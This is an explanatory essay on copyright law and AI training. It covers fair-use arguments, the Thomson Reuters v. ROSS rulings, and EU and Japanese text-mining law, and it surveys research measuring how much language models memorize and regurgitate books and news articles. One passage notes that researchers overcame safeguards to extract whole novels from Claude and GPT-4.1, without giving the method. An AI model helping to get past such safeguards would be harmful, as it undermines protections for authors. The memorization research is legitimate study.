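Brauneis argues that a computer doesn't learn in the sense that makes learning valuable. Teaching people to fish helps them feed themselves, but training a computer to fish does nothing for the computer. He says the right comparison is between people who learn without computers and people who are learning how to automate a task. If the law leaves learning unrestricted for the learner's sake, that reason doesn't apply to a model, though Brauneis accepts that the benefits to users should count. If the law leaves learning unrestricted because nobody owns ideas, it doesn't matter who extracts them, or whether anyone learns in the process.

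Being a company doesn't by itself set a developer apart from human learners either, because companies learn through their staff. An oil company may sell products based on what its scientists read in journals, and Texaco lost its case over photocopies, not over reading. The Copyright Office looks at the use rather than the user when it assesses whether copying is commercial. A for-profit company may train a model for research and publish the findings, while a nonprofit may sell access to its model. Under a Supreme Court test that the Office quotes, the question is whether the user profits from the material "without paying the customary price".

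A stronger version of the objection is that people publish work online because they want readers to change their minds, buy something, see an advertisement or remember the author's name, and a training program can do none of these things. Brauneis notes that some defenders call training "non-expressive" because it lacks this human response. Developers can't easily argue both that training is fair because nobody experiences the work and that it is fair because it is just like reading.

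Human audiences can also deny creators the benefits they hope for. In 2014, for example, the Ninth Circuit allowed viewers to record television programmes and skip the advertisements automatically. Brauneis answers that those viewers still watched the programme and could become fans of its makers. His argument is most persuasive for free web pages, whose owners depend on visitors. It is less persuasive for books that have been sold, because the author has already been paid for that copy, whether the buyer reads it, shelves it or scans it.

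Bruni also worries that models draw value from protected books without generating new copyright income that would encourage people to write. Many of a model's outputs may have no human author, so nobody would own copyright in them, whereas a human student who becomes a novelist adds to the works that copyright rewards. But outputs that nobody owns are free for everyone to use, and copyright has never entitled authors to all the value that others get from their books. Bruni's worry would be more convincing with evidence that people were writing less as a result.

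## The view that the law can decide without the comparison

When a federal appeals court approved Google's scanning of library books for a search index in 2015, it considered what the copying was for and whether the index could replace the books, not whether Google's computers read as people do. Some scholars, judges and legislatures would treat AI training the same way, without deciding how closely a model resembles a human learner. Their conclusions differ. The theory of non-expressive use, which the law professor Matthew Sag has defended since 2009, mostly favours developers, but the first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer.

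### Copying that conveys no expression

In *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (2009), Sag argued that copyright gives authors control over who may deliver their expression to an audience. A historian of the *Titanic* can't stop a rival from retelling the same facts in different words, because the rival's readers get none of the historian's expression. Readers also get none of it if a computer copies the historian's whole book but reports only how often it mentions lifeboats. On Sag's theory, this copying should normally be lawful because the complete copy doesn't reach readers.

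Sag relies mainly on four appeals court decisions. In *Sega*, players of Accolade's games never saw the console code that Accolade had copied. *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) concerned Turnitin, a service that checks student essays for plagiarism against an archive of earlier essays. Four high school students sued because it had archived theirs. The Fourth Circuit found fair use because Turnitin used the essays only for comparison. The archive might make an essay harder to sell to a term-paper website, but the court reasoned that Turnitin was reducing demand for the essays, not offering a substitute.

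The other two decisions arose from Google's scanning of library books. HathiTrust, a shared collection run by research libraries, let people search more than ten million scanned volumes. For books still in copyright, a search returned only page numbers and the number of matches, and the Second Circuit approved this in 2014. In the *Google Books* decision a year later, the same court also let Google show "snippets" of about an eighth of a page. Google limited these so tightly that the plaintiffs' researchers, after weeks of searching, recovered at most 16 percent of a book in scattered pieces. The principle therefore allows a little of a book's expression to reach the public, as long as it can't stand in for the original.

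In his brief in the OpenAI case, Sag sums up these decisions in one principle: copying that does not communicate "an author's original expression to a new audience" is fair use unless it causes significant market harm. To apply this principle, a court needs to know what the copier did and what the public received, but not how people learn. The two library decisions bind Judge Stein because his court is in the Second Circuit.

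### Sag's application to language models

Sag's amicus brief formally supports neither side, though most of it would help OpenAI and Microsoft. In a summary on his website, *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (Sag, 2026), he concedes that training begins with literal copying. But he says the influence of any one work on the model's parameters is "typically microscopic" and the output usually looks nothing like any training text. He concludes that training is highly transformative because developers copy the works to learn statistical patterns, not to give the works a new audience.

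Sag's argument that each work has only a microscopic influence is weaker than it seems. He himself writes that training data has enormous collective value, although each work adds almost nothing. If a small contribution excused copying each work, it would excuse copying all of them, and the owners object to the copying as a whole. His argument about outputs is stronger, because a model that never repeats a novel has not given the novel's expression to anyone.

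Sag's principle also suggests an answer to the objection that models absorb authors' expression, since under it what a model absorbs should matter only if the model later conveys it. A model might learn from thousands of thrillers how to delay a revelation, then use the technique in a story that contains no scene from any of them. The developer has still gained something valuable from those authors, but in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court let a publisher copy listings from a telephone directory, however much work had gone into compiling them.

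Sag accepts that models memorize some of their training text, and that even a tiny share of it, such as 0.001 percent of trillions of tokens, can be a large amount. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, that share would be 100 million tokens, or roughly 750 novels of 100,000 words each. He considers this memorization mostly irrelevant to fair use unless models ordinarily reproduce the text for users.

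Sag concedes two points to the plaintiffs. A product that uses a source's information to replace that source could weaken the incentive to produce it, and Sag thinks a court may count this as market harm. Downloading books from pirate collections could also count against a developer who bypassed a real market for legitimate copies. Judge Alsup treated the downloading as a separate use, but Sag would consider it under the fourth fair use factor, at least when it is part of training. He notes that publishers generally weren't offering digital collections for training at the time, so a court would have to decide whether buying and scanning millions of print books was a reasonable alternative. Anthropic later bought and scanned print books on a large scale, which suggests that the alternative was reasonable, at least for a company with that much money.

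### Westlaw's headnotes

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the Delaware case that the authors cited in *Bartz*, concerned a use that conveyed no copied expression to the public. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that prints headnotes, short summaries of the main legal points, above each court opinion. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write the headnotes. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. It asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

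ROSS then paid a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the memos also passed on the editors' judgment about which passage supported which point.

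ROSS's expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the texts and decided that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of those headnotes. The finished search engine drew on about ten million opinions and showed users only passages from those opinions, never the headnotes.

Bibas first considered fair use in 2023 and left it to a jury. He thought then that the answer depended partly on what the program had done with the headnotes. If it had only studied their language patterns to learn how to produce quotations from opinions, the copying would be transformative. On February 11, 2025, he revised that ruling and decided the question himself, against ROSS. He reasoned that ROSS had used the headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw, and that this was enough to decide the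 first factor, whatever the program had learned from them. *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes this as the first US ruling to reach a conclusion on fair use and AI training data. Bibas noted that the case before him involved only non-generative AI.

### The appeal

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed the ruling. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the case was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that ROSS's program "had to learn" what made a passage responsive to a question, and she defined machine learning as improving by analyzing examples. But the court rejected fair use for reasons that concerned ROSS's product, not whether the program learned as a law student does.

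ROSS also argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions for copyright to protect them. The court held that the editors had shown the small amount of creativity copyright requires by choosing which points to cover and how to describe them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to expression when there are very few ways to state an idea. That doctrine could plausibly apply to a one-sentence summary of a legal rule, but it wouldn't help a developer that trains on novels.

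The most important part of the ruling for AI developers concerns purpose. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a platform with the same purpose. In the opinion, as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court calls training an "intermediate step" that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". It judged the use by the final product and found that use "minimally transformative at best".

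ROSS relied on two of Sag's four cases. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the court distinguished them. Google's index served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas ROSS meant to replace Westlaw. The court also wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Accolade had to copy Sega's code to reach functional elements that nobody owned, but ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions and used headnotes because that was easier.

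The two courts disagreed on the third factor, the amount copied. Bibas had counted it in ROSS's favour because the public never received the headnotes, reasoning that is close to Sag's. ROSS pointed out on appeal that it had used less than a tenth of a percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The Third Circuit replied that each headnote is a complete work and that ROSS had taken more than it needed. Market harm also counted against ROSS. It had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

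Another Third Circuit decision clarifies the role of competition. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes, and had republished copyrighted technical standards that those codes incorporate. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that in April 2026 the court found this was probably fair use, although UpCodes copied the standards word for word. UpCodes had the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is, and the standards body hadn't proved that it was losing its market. So in the Third Circuit, at least, keeping copied expression from the public is not necessary for fair use, since UpCodes showed the public everything it copied. Nor is it sufficient, since Ross showed the public none of what it copied and its use was still not fair.

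Sag's principle can accommodate the result, because it makes an exception for significant market harm, and his concession about products that replace a particular source describes ROSS fairly well. But the result then depends mostly on the exception. Lawyers who left Westlaw had found another way to search for law, not another place to read its headnotes, and the harm came more from a rival service than from rival copies of the text. In *iParadigms*, the Fourth Circuit had disregarded lost demand that didn't come from substitution. Sag's brief was filed a month after the Third Circuit's decision and cites it only when discussing lawful access to training material.

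### What it means for generative AI

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's program "was not a generative AI", because it created no new expression. The court took particular care to make this distinction, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect other plaintiffs to test its reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, states his conclusion in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The decision does not bind Judge Stein in New York, though he may find it persuasive.

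Much would depend on how broadly a court describes a chatbot's purpose. ROSS had the same purpose as Westlaw if that purpose was to help lawyers find law, but a different one if it was to teach a program to rank passages. The Third Circuit chose the description that fits what customers were paying for. A chatbot that writes emails, code and poems has no single purpose like that, and it is hard to argue that it does the same job as a Grisham thriller. News publishers have a stronger argument, because people ask chatbots what happened today instead of opening a newspaper. Sag's concession about direct substitutes would also help them.

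The distinction between ease and necessity may be a bigger problem for developers, who would have to show that a model of similar ability needs copyrighted works they haven't licensed. Sag argues that clearing the rights to internet-scale data is "literally impossible". ASCAP, which collects fees for songwriters, divides them among a few million people, whereas the internet has hundreds of millions or billions of creators. Finding and paying each of them would often cost more than the permission was worth. This argument is much less convincing for books from large publishers, as is Lemley and Casey's similar one.

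### Freer machines than people

James Grimmelmann, who later co-wrote the essay on memorization for lawyers, reviewed many of the same technology cases in *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016). He observed that courts had concluded, almost by accident, that copyright is for humans only. Copying may infringe when people read the copies, but courts tend to find fair use when only computers do. He could see the logic, because copyright is based on the idea of authors writing for human readers, and a computer that indexes a novel is not a reader in that sense. But he found the results odd, because the rule favours automated bulk copying over the close reading that copyright is supposed to encourage, and gives people a surprisingly small place in the system.

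Texaco, for example, lost in court over its scientists' photocopies of single articles. A company that scanned every article in the same journals to build a search index would have had a stronger defence, although it copied far more.

Developers who invoke human learning usually ask for the same freedom as people, but under these decisions a machine may already have more. According to the theory of non-expressive use, the difference arises because the rule distinguishes between uses, not between people and machines. Anyone may run a word count on a copied book, and a company that copies books for its staff to read is as liable as a student would be. This explanation is consistent and fits what authors sell, since people who buy novels are paying for the expression. It fits the scientists' case less well, because they wanted only the data but had to read the prose to get it. A court can decide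 a case without comparing people and machines, but anyone who asks whether the resulting rule is fair will probably end up comparing them.

### Laws written for machine analysis

Some legislatures have dealt with machine analysis directly. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, as amended in 2018 and in effect since January 2019, allows anyone to use a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example and covers commercial companies as well as researchers. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

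The test is close to Sag's, but it depends more on the purpose of the use than on what reaches the public. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in its 2024 guidance that a developer may have more than one purpose. A company that trains a model on one illustrator's pictures so that it will output their creative expression also intends people to enjoy that expression, so Article 30-4 does not protect the company. The agency also gives copying a database sold for data analysis as an example of unreasonable prejudice. A Japanese court applying that example to ROSS would have to decide whether Westlaw was such a database.

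The European Union took a different approach in its 2019 copyright directive, which defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for this purpose in scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't remove that right. Article 4 extends the permission to everyone, including companies, but lets owners opt out, which they should do in a machine-readable way for works online.

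The opt-out has no counterpart in human learning. Article 4 lets a novelist forbid a company to search a published book for patterns by computer, but the novelist can't reserve a right to stop readers from noticing them. European lawmakers evidently didn't think that letting people learn from a work settled whether it may be analysed by machine, but they didn't require a licence for all machine analysis either.

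The opt-out's effect depends on its form. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a dataset of captioned images. The picture agency's website carried a notice in ordinary English prohibiting automated downloading. Kneschke lost, and in December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court upheld the decision, finding that the notice had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021.

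The directive predates ChatGPT, and scholars disagree about whether it covers generative models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs, which makes sense only if lawmakers thought the exception could apply to training. But in a 2025 study for the European Parliament, the law professor Nicola Lucchi argued that generative training is a poor fit for exceptions meant for analysis. A company that trains a chatbot wants a product that writes, rather than the list of correlations a researcher would want from mining medical papers.

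### When the output is prose

Lucchi's objection applies to non-expressive use generally. Turnitin produced a plagiarism report, and HathiTrust produced page numbers. A chatbot produces stories, articles and explanations for people to read, sometimes in place of human writing. If the point of copying millions of novels is to build something that writes fiction, calling the use non-expressive seems to ignore its purpose.

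Sag replies that the expression in the output is usually not the plaintiffs' expression. *Sega* supports him, because Accolade's video games were also expressive works and competed with Sega's own. The analogy is imperfect, since Accolade needed only the technical requirements for compatibility, whereas a developer that trains on novels wants to know how good fiction is written. But the case does show that copying can be fair even when the resulting product is expressive and competes with the copied work.

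Sag also rejects the theory of market dilution, which he calls speculation about collective harms in a system of individual rights.

His reply about outputs depends on models rarely repeating their training text to users. The ChatGPT logs in the OpenAI case support this for a filtered service, and if courts look at realistic use, as Sag recommends, the filter counts in OpenAI's favour. This is harder to check for a model that anyone can download. Its users can remove the filters, prompt it however they like and train it further, and the original developer has no logs to show a court.

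## How much of their training text models store

When a developer releases a model for download, researchers can run it themselves and see the probability it gives each token, which lets them measure what it has memorized without access to the developer's records. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel but very little of most other books that researchers have tested.

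### Measuring extraction

Researchers usually look for memorized text by trying to get the model to output it, which is called extraction. In the standard test, they take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and give the model the first 50. The text counts as extracted if the model continues with exactly the next 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

In its simplest form, the test always picks the likeliest next token, so each passage either passes or fails. But chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, and a passage that fails may still appear now and then. A more informative measure is p, the probability that the model will produce the whole continuation. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each given the correct text before it:

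p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.955, the probability p that someone who enters the prefix will get the exact 50-token continuation is 0.955⁵⁰, or about 0.10. The chance of getting it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, since (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every try fails. With p at 0.10, seven tries give slightly better than even odds. Lowering the probability per token to 0.90 cuts p to about 0.005 and raises the number of tries needed for even odds to about 135. Researchers can calculate p without making any of these tries, because one pass of the passage through the model gives all 50 token probabilities.

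A match is evidence of memorization only if the model would have been unlikely to write the same words without training on them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. With ten-token continuations (seven or eight words), the model reproduced about 7.5 percent of the passages from its training data and 1.8 percent of the others. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore ordinary prediction, and a match that short proves little. With 50-token continuations (about 38 words), the figures were 0.74 percent and almost zero, so an exact match of that length is strong evidence of memorization.

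They also tried a published method for finding a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method had worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which its inventors took as evidence of memorization. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured p for 200 books in 14 downloadable models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest to include famous books, obscure ones and works by writers who were suing Meta. Mark Lemley, who co-wrote *Fair Learning*, has represented AI companies in copyright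 cases.

The researchers began a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.001, or one try in a thousand. This requires the model to give the correct tokens a probability of about 0.87 on average. They then calculated the share of each book's text that fell within at least one extracted continuation.

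For Llama 3.1 70B, that share was about 96 percent for the first Harry Potter novel and 49 percent for *The Alchemist*, but less than 2 percent for most books. When the researchers drew passages at random from all of Books3, they could extract only about 0.6 percent of them. This average is low even though the model stores a few books almost whole.

The table gives results at stricter levels of p for the Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*. Pythia 12B is a smaller model also trained on Books3.

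| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

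Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters of the Harry Potter novel, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue. They used a procedure that compares several possible continuations and keeps the most likely one. They otherwise helped only by supplying a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

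As a check, they ran the same test on novels published in 2025, after Llama's training, and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places. So the high figures for older books are very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

The low figures are less reliable, because a longer prefix can bring out more text. The researchers extracted about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. A person who has to type in 600 words of a novel to get the next 38 already has the book, so this result is evidence about what the model stores, not about piracy. For some other books, even the longest prefixes brought out very little.

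At least on this measure, therefore, plaintiffs who describe a model as a copy of everything in its training data are wrong about most books, and developers who say that models contain only statistical correlations are wrong about a few. Llama 3.1 70B memorized little text from most of the plaintiffs' books in *Kadrey*, but a good deal from *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The results vary so much, even between books by one author, that Cooper and colleagues doubt a class action can settle claims about memorization.

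### Stored text that nobody can extract

The threshold of one in a thousand was deliberately strict. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues set a different threshold for each book, based on a newer book by the same author. For *The Hunger Games* they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which was published after Llama 3.1 was trained, and left out its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. The threshold is the probability of the most predictable remaining passage in the newer book, and any passage in the older book with a higher probability counts as memorized.

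By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. A fourth book showed almost no memorization. But the probability thresholds are tiny, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone entering its prefix a thousand times a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The researchers estimate that one could extract 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within a more realistic 100,000 tries.

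A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens averages about 0.38 per token. So at the weak end, "memorized" means that the model predicts the wording better than it predicts anything in the author's newer book, but still usually gets the next word wrong. The 68.5 percent figure is good evidence that training left a detailed trace of the novel's wording in the parameters, but much weaker evidence that the model contains a copy anyone could use. Whether the law would treat such a trace as a copy is a separate question.

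### Commercial chatbots

Most commercial developers keep their best models' parameters to themselves, and their chatbots often refuse to recite copyrighted books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a sentence or two from the beginning of each book. To avoid counting coincidences, they included only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

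| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The researchers had to overcome safeguards to get these results from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok. They also used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they store. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which is evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, not about how much text the model stores. All four developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

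Claude also produced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most of the experiments, which covered 13 books, recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The researchers would probably have recovered even less of a typical book, because they had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text, though: Grok produced 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

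The experiment matters mainly as evidence that commercial models, like downloadable ones, can store whole books. Few people are likely to use a chatbot this way to avoid buying a novel. Extracting the Harry Potter book from Claude cost about $120 in fees, and the Gemini version, which cost $2.44, was incomplete.

### How much room a model has

No model could store all of its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used compression to estimate how much information a model can hold. If a model gives a token probability p, a program that uses the model to compress text needs about −log₂ p bits for that token, so predictable text takes up little space. If the model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.955, the whole passage takes only about 3 bits.

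Suppose another model has learned English equally well but has never seen the passage, and gives each correct token a probability of 0.3. That model needs about 87 bits to encode the passage. The difference, roughly 84 bits, is how much the first model has stored about this passage in particular.

To find the limit, the researchers trained small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers added more strings, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

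At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. That is nearly 17,000 times what the model can hold. Even if compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, less than a thousandth of it would fit. But the model has room for many particular works, since 3.6 gigabytes is enough for some 6,000 uncompressed novels of 100,000 words, at about 600 kilobytes each.

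The estimate of 3.6 bits is rough. The models in the random-token experiment had at most about 20 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, measured with invented facts. Even at 0.8 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model would have room for more than a thousand novels.

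A model trained on ordinary text also uses some of its capacity for patterns that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages, the amount stored about individual passages rose until the models were full, then fell as the researchers added more text. As it fell, the models got better at predicting pages they hadn't seen. With the largest datasets, the models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones. The researchers concluded that the passages the models still completed correctly reflected generalization rather than memorization.

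Differences between the experiments may explain how that conclusion can hold even though a model can recite a novel. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates so that each passage would appear once, and they reported averages. A commercial training set may contain many copies of a famous novel. Cooper and colleagues also object that some passages treated as unseen may have had near copies in the training data, which would hide memorization.

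The averages support Sag's claim that a single work usually has a microscopic influence on a model when the work appears only once among trillions of tokens. They don't show how much a model stores of a book that appears hundreds of times.

### Why models store some works and not others

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on repetition in training data. They randomly assigned passages from old books, Wikipedia articles and other sources to appear in the data up to 256 times, or not at all. They then trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

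The more often a passage appeared in the training data, the better the models memorized it. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset, and the larger model needed fewer copies. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made its wording measurably more probable, but the model began to reproduce passages exactly only at 16 copies. A court deciding whether this model had memorized a passage that appeared four times would get a different answer depending on which measure it used.

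When a passage appeared in training also mattered. The finished model had not memorized passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, because later training had overwritten them. Passages that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than passages spread throughout training.

The experiment also helps explain why models memorize so much more of Harry Potter than of *Sandman Slim*. When passages from popular and unpopular old books appeared equally often in the training data, the smaller models memorized them about equally well, and the larger ones memorized the popular books only slightly better. Fame alone seems to matter little. Models probably memorize famous books because the training data contains more copies of them, along with many quotations from them.

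According to *Merlin* (2026), Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that memorization increases by about the same amount each time the number of copies of a text in the training data doubles. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examined fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In datasets with many duplicates, such as the Enron company's emails, duplication accounted for most of the memorization. Simple, predictable text is also easier to memorize, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026).

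Larger models generally memorize more. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), another study of fine-tuning, reports average memorization rates of 12.2 percent for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, 21.8 percent for one with 12 billion and 25.7 percent for one with 70 billion. The last model belonged to a different family, so size may not be the only reason for its higher rate.

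Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training. *Merlin* cites a 2022 finding by Lee and colleagues that this cut exact memorization about tenfold. But near copies, such as two editions of a novel with different spelling, contribute about 80 percent as much to memorization as exact ones, so deleting only identical text will leave much of the problem in place. Developers can also change the training procedure to discourage memorization, which lowered the rate in every model that *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* tested. Wei and colleagues recommend using more data overall and placing sensitive texts early in training.

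Training on more data doesn't always reduce memorization, however. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3 generally memorized more than Llama 1 or Llama 2 models of similar size. Llama 1 trained on about 1 trillion tokens, according to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so Llama 3 should have memorized less of any particular book if all else were equal. The larger dataset may have contained more copies of popular books, or Meta may have repeated text it considered especially useful, but outsiders can't check this without the training data.

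Memorization depends partly on developers' decisions, so a court or legislature could take those decisions into account. Cooper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may be less willing to protect a developer that knowingly increased the risk of memorization, for example by duplicating particular books in the training data.

### What ChatGPT users receive

In the news cases, as in the book cases, OpenAI relies on logs of ChatGPT's responses to users. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, a rate of 0.00012 percent. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent, and the longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words long. OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a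 brief on October 23, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

A low rate like this is compatible with extensive memorization. A memorized passage reaches a user only if the user enters a prompt that could elicit it, the model reproduces it, and the company's filter lets it through. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains such a prompt, the model reproduces the passage half the time, and the filter misses one in five of those responses. Users would then receive the passage in only one conversation in a million, even though the model has memorized it.

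The conversation logs are better evidence than the extraction tests on whether ChatGPT gives people copies of articles they would otherwise read on a publisher's site, because the logs measure the result of all three steps and the tests measure only the middle one.

The publishers' experts also tried to make the models reproduce articles. They used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that aren't available in the consumer version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each. These figures suggest that the models memorized little of a typical news story. But PPC Land reports that the *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.6 percent of those would be 156,000 articles.

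A magistrate judge in the case noted that OpenAI keeps "tens of billions" of ChatGPT logs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. If the rate in the sample held for all of them, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim reproductions.

The search for verbatim text also leaves out other output the publishers object to, such as close summaries. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers and their expert had expected between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations to contain relevant material. In a sample of 20 million, that would be 200 to 1,200 conversations.

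The publishers don't accept that the sample is representative. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them. The court had earlier suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their conversations afterwards, according to a proposed order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). If many did, the remaining logs would understate how often users received copied articles.

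## What people remember of what they read, and when the law calls it copying

Someone who has just finished a novel can usually retell the plot but seldom recite a page. Comparisons between models and readers tend to take this for granted. Psychologists have measured how quickly people forget the wording of what they hear or read. They have also studied people who learn whole books by heart and people who repeat other people's ideas without knowing it. American courts have been ruling on unconscious copying since 1924.

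### Wording and meaning

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs published an experiment in which 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage they heard one test sentence and had to say whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. Some changes altered the meaning and others only the form. If a passage had contained "The landlord sold the piano to a dentist", then "A dentist sold the piano to the landlord" would change the meaning, and "The landlord sold a dentist the piano" would change only the form.

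When the test sentence came straight after the original, people noticed changes in both form and meaning. After another 80 syllables of the passage, well under a minute of speech, they did little better than chance at detecting changes in form but still did well with changes in meaning. Sachs concluded that people keep the exact wording only as long as they need it to understand the sentence.

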